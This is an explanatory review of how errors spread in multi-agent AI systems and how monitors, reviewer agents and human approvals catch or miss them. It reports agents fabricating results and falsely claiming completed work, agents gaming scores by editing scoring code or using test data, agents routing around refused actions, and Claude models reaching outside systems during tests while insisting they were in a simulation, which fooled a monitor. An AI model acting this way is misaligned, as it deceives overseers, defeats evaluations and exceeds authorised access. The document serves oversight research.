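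The error began when the agent decided to rename an account, but the visible symptom was the long wait. The agent's false belief that Alex had received the question linked the two and persisted from turn to turn. Two of the agent's observations contained evidence of the mistake, but it used neither.

A reviewer who read only the agent's latest report would have found the reasonable explanation that a colleague was slow to answer. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to check who had received the message. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have let it try again, but would not have changed the account's name back.

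### What happened in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues then studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which agents failed to answer research questions. For each run, a separate instance of the language model Claude identified the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, traced those consequences, and looked for evidence against its diagnosis.

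Errors in the Who&When runs usually entered early. The median error appeared 18% of the way through, and the median gap between an error and its symptom was 67% of the run. Of the 95 errors, 42% were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information, and 26% were fabrications, such as an agent reporting a lookup it had never made. Another 11% arose when an agent misread or dropped an observation. In some runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task, so the other agents worked on the wrong question.

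In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. The agent never mentioned it in 41 of those runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

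An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and some of these runs had no explicit flag. Four of the responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

That last result partly reflects how the researchers chose the runs. A run in which agents fully repaired their only error would probably have succeeded, so it would not have been in the sample. The 95 runs therefore show how uncorrected errors lead to failure, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents correct themselves. Duan and colleagues, who also included errors that didn't end in failure, found that agents recovered from about half of the errors. The annotator of the 95 runs also knew that each run had failed, which may have made the contradicting evidence look more obvious than it was at the time.

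### Why a new plan can repeat the old mistake

An agent chooses its next action partly based on what it believes about the task. Suppose the agent waiting for Alex had noticed that it was stuck and made a new plan. If it still believed that Alex had the question, it might have waited longer, sent a reminder in the same conversation or reported that Alex was unavailable. None of these would have worked. To recover, the agent had to discard the false belief and every conclusion based on it.

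Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinating agent directs several specialists. The coordinator tracks progress and can detect when the team is stuck in a loop. Magentic-One flagged problems more often than the other systems did, but its new plans typically changed the next action and kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop then returned in a different form.

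Restoring an agent to a saved state has a similar limitation. The annotator judged that going back to the moment just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

Agents can repair errors reliably when a check identifies a specific, local fault. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes research papers. Over five runs, its checks caught 85 errors, including citations that pointed to nothing and tables too wide for their columns, and the agent responsible fixed each one before the next stage. These errors were easier to fix than a false belief about the world. The count also excludes any errors that the checks missed.

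### One symptom, several causes

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure. They derived it from 150 records of agent runs, and their collection now has more than 1,600 annotated records from seven systems. Annotators who applied the taxonomy agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

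The taxonomy has three categories of failure. System design failures include repeating steps and ignoring the task's requirements. Failures between agents include drifting off the task and not asking for clarification. Verification failures include stopping too early, checking too little and approving something incorrect.

These labels describe what went wrong, but a developer may not be able to work out from them what to fix. Wang and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs. The underlying errors were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six garbled handovers between agents, four misread observations and two faulty task descriptions. The verifier had to check where a claimed fact came from to catch a fabrication, and compare the team's task with the user's original request to catch a garbled handover.

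Even people can mislabel where an error began. In the Who&When collection, people had marked the decisive mistake in each run. Claude placed the error's origin before the marked mistake in 37 of 88 runs, usually because the plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

A more serious problem affected 26 of the collection's 58 Magentic-One runs. The model provider's content filter blocked a call by the coordinator and ended the run. In 25 of these cases, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those failures. This finding is more certain than the others because it came from a text search and did not rely on Claude's judgement.

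### Tracing an error back to its origin

A checker that reads from start to finish may blame a step after the actual mistake. For example, a model might settle on a wrong diagnosis in its second step and recommend a dangerous drug in its fifth. The checker may accept the diagnosis because it fits the symptoms mentioned so far, then blame the fifth step.

A different research team, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, developed a method called PRO to look further back:

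1. A model judges whether the earlier steps support each step, and whether that step supports the next one.
2. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, the model divides that part of the reasoning into smaller steps and checks it again.
3. The model lists up to five possible sources of the error, including the step where the problem became visible.
4. It rewrites each suspect step, tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and uses the results to choose the most likely source.

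On 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, PRO located the first error about as well as a method that only reads forward, or up to six percentage points better, depending on the model. The gains were larger on medical reasoning, where PRO with Qwen2.5-32B located 40.0% of the errors, compared with 27.6% for the forward method. But PRO also raised more false alarms, accepting 71.1% of the sound medical chains, compared with 81.8% for the forward method.

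On an arithmetic task of adjustable length, the forward method scored slightly higher than PRO on the shortest version (99.4% to 98.4%), but PRO scored higher on the longest (56.5% to 46.6%). The extra work of looking back therefore seems to help most when an error has had time to spread. The researchers tested single chains of reasoning and planted the errors in the medical and arithmetic tasks, so PRO may do less well on the long, messy records that agents produce.

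### Which controls would have reached the error

For each of the 95 failed runs, Claude also judged which controls could have seen the error and reached the affected part of the system. Claude could name several controls per run but had to choose one as the most direct.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 |
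| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 40% | 14 |
| Record of where each stored fact came from | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Rules on permitted actions during the run | 32% | 3 |
| Tests with known results | 21% | 8 |
| Rules for communication between agents | 19% | 4 |
| Separating trusted from untrusted information | 4% | 1 |
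| Saved states to return to | 1% | 0 |

An independent judge would have reached the most runs, but a record of sources was most often the direct remedy. A rule against storing any fact without a source would have blocked many fabrications when an agent tried to record them. Saved states came last, probably because they can't detect an error, so an agent can go back to one only after something else has found the problem.

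All these figures are a model's estimates of which controls might have helped. Nobody reran the agents with any of those controls in place, and no person checked a sample of the annotations. The 74% for an independent judge is especially likely to be too high, because it assumes the judge would recognise the importance of evidence the agents had ignored. A real judge might ignore it too, and would sometimes stop runs that were going well.

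### When a test environment and a model failed together

The 95 runs took place in test environments, and in 92 of them the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system. In four incidents with more serious consequences, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

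Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. But the models also had evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it was not. When researchers reran it from points in the record and strengthened those signs, it acknowledged possible harm more often but still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous.

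Another model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it had access to a complete replica of the internet. It later recognised its mistake and stopped. In most reruns it continued, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

The models' explanations also misled reviewers. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, taking the models' stated beliefs largely at face value when they disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements.

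Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did better and reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. During the incidents, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products.

### What a reviewer agent should see

A reviewer agent, a model instance that examines another instance's work, can notice things the worker missed even if both are copies of the same model. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its incident one at a time, without the preceding context. These instances were much more likely than the original to read the outputs as signs of a real system.

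This is good evidence for starting the reviewer with a fresh context, which also keeps the earlier conversation from priming the reviewer. But it comes from one incident, and asking directly about a single output may also encourage closer attention. The reviewer still needs the user's original request, because if it receives only a manager's garbled version, it may approve a good answer to the wrong question.

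The reviewer should also have the raw evidence, because a finished report can hide the error. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) describes a team of agents working on a physics paper. One agent added a chart whose code assumed 20 measurements per case, although the data contained 100. A second agent read the code, found the mistake and corrected the confidence interval from 0.101–0.143 to 0.112–0.130. The original interval was more than twice as wide as it should have been, but it was not obviously wrong, so only a reviewer who compared the code with the data could have detected the error.

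Such discrepancies are common in papers written by agents. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 135 papers by nine agents working on open research problems. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed that the agent had completed work it had not. The closing message of a run is no more reliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. According to Luthra and colleagues, earlier research by Luo and colleagues found that automated research was much easier to audit with full records and code than with the final paper alone.

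### Evidence outside the record

Sometimes even the complete record of a run isn't enough to judge it, because success depends on something the agent cannot observe. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly revise a piece of work for simulated users whose responses it could not see. They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each revision: the agent's own verdict, the verdict of a strong judge that read the work and every change to it, and an outside evaluator's measurement of the users' response.

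The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the revisions made no difference or made things worse. When the system relied on the agent's verdict, it accepted every revision, so the work ended up 19% below the best level it had reached. The strong judge did better than accepting everything, but 44% of the revisions it accepted had made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

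On another task, where the work itself showed whether it met the requirements, the judge accepted no false improvements. This suggests that the judge's main problem was missing information. The outside evaluator's advantage also seems to have come from deciding what to keep. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether a revision had passed, the average result was 110.0, close to the 113.0 it reached with full measurements. The experiment was a small pilot with one agent, so the exact figures may not carry over to other work.

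A judge's consistency can hide this lack of information. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of scoring agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. When a language-model judge assessed the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so asking it for a second opinion would add almost nothing. Yet it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time.

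A simple program inspected the record around the point where an agent committed to an action, and identified all 11 cases in which an agent had committed too early. Judging whether agents had followed company policy was harder, and none of the automatic methods did better than assuming that every agent had complied.

### Whether the reviewer should be a different model

Using a different model family for the reviewer should reduce shared errors, though strong models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. A different family might also help because models may favour their own work, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard. It compared how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose another model's, and only 51% of the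 earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

*PADMÉ* (2026) tested three models as judges of agent runs. One was 9.1 percentage points more accurate on its own runs than on other models' runs, one showed almost no difference, and one was 15.7 points less accurate. The differences largely followed how hard each model's runs were to judge. These figures measure accuracy, not leniency, but they give little reason to expect every model to judge its own family's work poorly.

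A reviewer from the same system can also be useful if it has clear instructions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a coordinating agent was instructed to double-check its assistants' results. Researchers who read the underlying records found five cases in which an assistant had invented or misrepresented a result, and the coordinator had caught all five before the final draft. Five cases is a small sample, but it suggests that a fresh context, good evidence and an explicit instruction to check may matter more than which model does the review.

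### Keeping the score away from the agent

An agent that grades its own work can raise its score without improving the work. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, found this in a pilot study in which agents tried to improve published machine-learning models for scientific problems. In five of the 12 tasks, an agent inflated its results in one or more of these ways:

- It tested the model only on a favourable part of the data.
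- It used information from test data that should have stayed hidden.
- It changed how the program calculated the score.
- It wrote the desired outputs directly into the code.

The researchers note that this needn't involve bad intent. Many of the original projects had unclear scoring rules or no fixed split between training and test data, so the agents could choose whatever gave the best score.

For the main study, Zhong and colleagues repaired the projects and split the work among three agents. The first improved the model but had no access to the test data. The second ran the finished model on that data and calculated the score. The third, which had no part in producing the work, read the full record of the run and looked for cheating.

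Four different agents worked on 25 tasks under these rules, and the auditor found no cheating. To check the auditor, the researchers had three different agents re-examine half of the runs, and these also found none. Auditors from all three model families caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, so the choice of family made no visible difference for fairly blatant cheating. The study can't show which safeguard mattered most, because the researchers repaired the projects, hid the test data and added the auditor all at once.

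A hidden test can also lose its value with repeated use. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that revise both their methods and the tests they use to judge those methods. It measures the gap between an agent's score on its own tests and its performance on an evaluation it never sees. One remedy is to use an outside test to decide which revisions to keep. But *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that when the same hidden test is used on many successive revisions, passing it no longer guarantees real improvement. Each acceptance or rejection reveals a little about the test, so after enough attempts the surviving revisions may suit the test better than the job.

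## People as the checkpoint

A human reviewer may know things about the task that no agent in the system knows. But Claude did not judge human review to be the most direct remedy for any of the 95 failed runs. A person's chance of catching an error depends on what they can see, when they see it and how much harmless material they must look through first.

### Approving, inspecting and watching

People can approve each of an agent's actions before it happens, inspect the work at set points, or watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Approvals and inspections are human checkpoints because the work waits until a person has judged it. An agent that is only being watched keeps working unless someone interrupts it.

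| Arrangement | Time | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A few seconds, perhaps hundreds of times a day | The action and its likely effects | What the action does and whether it is safe here |
| Inspecting at set points | Minutes or hours at each point | The result, the evidence for it and the steps behind it | The subject, well enough to judge the method |
| Watching and interrupting | Attention for as long as the agent works | A live view and a control that works in time | What normal progress looks like |

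*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed designs for human involvement and found that only runtime approval pauses the agent so that a person can make a decision. Because every pause takes time, some coding tools run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and ask for approval only when an action would reach outside it.

The person also needs enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any instructions.

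Inspection allows more time, but there may be far more to read. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which the agents of Magentic-One had to find the two US presidents whose birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words.

Someone watching an agent has to make sense of similar material while the agent is still acting. The median turn in Claude Code, a coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). That leaves little time to notice and stop an error.

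### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was always to refuse.

Researchers hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a classifier judges each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

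The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses were unrelated to the classifier's. A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Even so, these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large gap.

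Evidence from real use is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose which mode to use, so the tasks may have differed.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that failures in user review had contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of those reports, and uninformative prompts played a part in 31, with some reports involving both.

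Refusing an agent's request blocks only that action, and unless the person explains the objection, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended limit.

### Why attention falls when errors are rare

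Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without properly looking for evidence against it. People also become less vigilant when they rarely find a problem. A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so account for more of the later responses.

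If one request in 500 is dangerous, a person who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones has to read about 3,700 requests for each one they stop (500 / 0.136), which takes about ten hours at ten seconds per request. A person who catches 5% has to read 10,000 requests, which takes nearly 28 hours. A safer agent makes more harmless requests between dangerous ones, which is why Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

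Reviewers of finished code may also relax with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes AI agents proposed to openly available software. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth.

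In the same software projects, approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same months of 2025, so general leniency doesn't explain the trend. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because if reviewers had just gained better reasons for trust, they should have kept inspecting as closely as before.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Approval rates followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against the idea that the agents simply improved over time. But experienced reviewers might also have learned to give agents more suitable tasks. Even in their last tenth of reviews, they approved only 42.4% of the time.

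Some experienced users seem to change how they supervise AI instead of no longer supervising it. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who have completed about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving actions to watching for problems. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). This suggests that they were paying attention, but it doesn't measure how many errors they missed, and Claude itself classified the reasons for interrupting.

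### Reasoning that readers accept

When an agent explains its reasoning, a person can check the explanation for mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people do this using 400 everyday moral situations, each shown as a picture with a short text. A model judged whether the behaviour was acceptable and gave its reasons. The researchers left some explanations sound and added one type of error to each of the others: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

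Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models did a similar task.

| Planted error | People who reported an error | Detection by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. If they raised false alarms at the same rate on the flawed explanations, they truly recognised only about 28% of the missing steps, compared with 63% of the contradictions and 60% of the inventions.

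Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements. A missing step is harder to spot because it isn't on the page, so it helps to know in advance what should be there. For example, the people who noticed that PaLM 2 had dropped "hypochlorite" when sorting words could compare its list with the four words in the question.

Telling a checker to look for omissions also helps, but it increases false alarms. A model given a general instruction detected 31% of the missing steps. An instruction that described the types of error raised this to 79%, and in both cases the model wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. An instruction aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

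Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 50.4% of explanations that used words such as "might" and "perhaps", but in only 40.5% of those that used words such as "clearly" and "definitely". The wording hardly changed their agreement with the verdict or their stated trust. People who missed a planted error trusted the model about as much as people who had read a sound explanation.

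Moral judgements often have no agreed answer, so readers may do better in subjects where they can check the conclusion. Some readers may also have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to need stating. On the other hand, Park and colleagues asked directly whether there was an error, and people who read an explanation during other work are not reminded to look for one.

People checking a model's reasoning may also look for the wrong signs of error. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human errors follow patterns that help others anticipate them. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, make more when they are tired, and often admit what they don't know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong and may say that they don't know calculus. A language model can answer a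 difficult question well, then make an absurd mistake on a simple one, and sound equally confident about both.

Human checkers face a serious difficulty because they have no experience of reasoning as a language model does. On the navy ships, by contrast, the plotter had usually taken bearings before and knew how they went wrong.

The contrast is probably less sharp now than when Schneier and Sanders drew it in January 2025. Models' errors have patterns, since different models often fail on the same questions. Claude Code also asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of its limits, though it may not ask at the right moments. These patterns would help a person only if the person already expected them or had time to learn them.

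### Who caught the errors at the synchrotron

People caught errors in the X-ray experiments that Luthra and colleagues audited in November 2026. The experiments ran at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. One scientist told a lead agent what to investigate, and the lead agent directed specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. The work took more than 50 active hours over three sessions.

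The system kept every message, so the researchers could trace who introduced each error, who first caught it and who reported fixing it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Introduced by the lead agent | 53 | 73 | 64 |
| Introduced by specialist agents | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Caught by the scientist | 17 | 14 | 26 |
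| Caught by the lead agent | 41 | 66 | 69 |
| Caught by specialist agents | 29 | 82 | 48 |
| Fixed by the scientist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed by the lead agent | 27 | 25 | 22 |
| Fixed by specialist agents | 9 | 31 | 30 |
| Several participants involved | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| One participant made, caught and fixed the error | 13% | 7% | 9% |

Some errors had no identifiable origin. Fix counts are lower than error counts because 32–41% of the corrections needed only a clarification, not a repair, and because no fix is attributed to anyone in the table when the same message reported the error and the fix.

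The scientist caught 57 of the 392 errors, or about 15%, while writing less than 1% of the text. Only two of these were the scientist's own. The agents did nearly all the repairs, so the scientist contributed mostly by detecting errors.

In one of those catches, the scientist had asked for the instrument's minimum step between measurements to be 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that the system had this setting. The scientist later saw on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing. The agent that chose the positions then found that its program was not applying the setting properly and fixed it.

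The lead agent had already checked the setting, and checking the configuration again would have confirmed the same number. The scientist saw the setting's effect in a plot and recognised it as a sign of an error because they knew what the positions should look like. Luthra and colleagues found much the same in other cases. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and that the analysis had assigned orientations where the data had no valid peaks.

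The agents were useful checks on the scientist too. The lead agent caught a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. When the scientist said that no data had been collected yet, it pointed to the files on disk.

The team also adapted when one member became less reliable. In the second experiment, the lead agent had a smaller context window, and the system had to condense its record of the conversation 21 times. The specialists caught 43 of the lead agent's 73 errors, many of which were false statements about the specialists' own programs.

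These results come from one scientist, one instrument and one agent platform, and a scientist with less expertise might have caught far fewer errors. The audit also had no comparison with agents working alone and could count only errors that somebody noticed.

Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the labelling. Two OpenAI models confirmed 84% and 79% of its full accounts of who introduced, caught and fixed each error, and a person confirmed 18 of 21. Among the accounts that both OpenAI models confirmed, 58–70% of corrections involved several participants, almost the same share as among all the accounts. So the overall pattern seems more reliable than any single attribution.

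### When a person and an AI do better together

Team members can correct each other's errors and still do worse together than the best member would alone. Suppose an AI answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and a person working alone answers 70 correctly. When the person reviews the AI's answers, they correct six of its 15 errors but overrule 11 of its 85 right answers. Together they get 80 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

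In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who know a task well can more easily tell when to rely on the AI. Combinations also tended to do worse on decision tasks and better on tasks that involved creating content.

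These experiments predate today's agents, and AI now outperforms people on many more tasks, so having a person review every answer may lower accuracy more often than it used to. Keeping a person involved may still be worthwhile if they prevent one disaster, even if they also make a few unnecessary corrections. Average accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts a misclassified photograph the same as a deleted database.

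The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. It found tentative evidence of better results in the studies that had such features.

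AI explanations were associated with team gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. This fits the finding that readers trust flawed explanations when they miss the errors. The studies also differed in other ways, so only an experiment that varies the feedback can show whether it causes the improvement.

In medicine, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that most of the 140 studies it reviewed reported benefits for teams of clinicians and AI, particularly in interpreting diagnostic tests. But the studies defined success inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of patients' health. A reported benefit may also mean only that clinicians did better with AI than without it, which would not be enough to count as a success under Vaccaro and colleagues' stricter comparison.

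### Responsibility without the means to oversee

Passi and Singh argue that companies often make users responsible for overseeing agents without giving them the means to do it. To step in effectively, a person must know what the agent can and cannot do, observe enough of its work, and have real control over it. Builders tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Without that account, users may not know when to intervene.

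The person may then become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others had more power to prevent. A developer who approves a harmful script after seeing only its name is formally in control but has no fair chance of spotting the harm.

The argument draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The researchers found the fault only when they reviewed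 the procedure.

In another task, the agent had to classify when a fly's legs were moving and when they were on the ground. The same researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If the lines don't alternate, an earlier step in the analysis went wrong. Like the plot of measured positions at the synchrotron, this plot lets an expert judge a long chain of calculations at a glance.

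A person checking a good plot can still miss errors. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The plot may look normal even though every label is on the wrong frame. A program that compares the frame numbers would be better suited to finding this error than a person looking at the plot.

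Passi and Singh therefore want builders to add friction at points where a person can inspect, question or redirect the work. They also want organisations that use agents to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop a run. Their cases show how oversight fails, but the fieldwork wasn't designed to measure how often it fails or how much these changes would help.

The strongest case for putting people at points that call for judgement is that they seem to engage more there. Claude Code's users reject 3% of its requests to take individual actions, but 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections are surely changes of mind or matters of taste rather than caught errors. Still, users are well placed to judge from a plan whether the agent has understood what they want.

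Luthra and colleagues recommend a similar division. Programs would handle routine checks, the system would accept low-risk decisions automatically, and people would approve safety-critical actions and decide questions of scientific judgement. Their own system did not always follow this division, since the agent that operated the instrument asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly.

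Besides approving the plan, a person has to see the agent's results while there is still time to change the work. The scientist wanted the 0.01 mm minimum step, and nobody reading the plan or the settings would have found a fault, because the error became visible only in the measurements.
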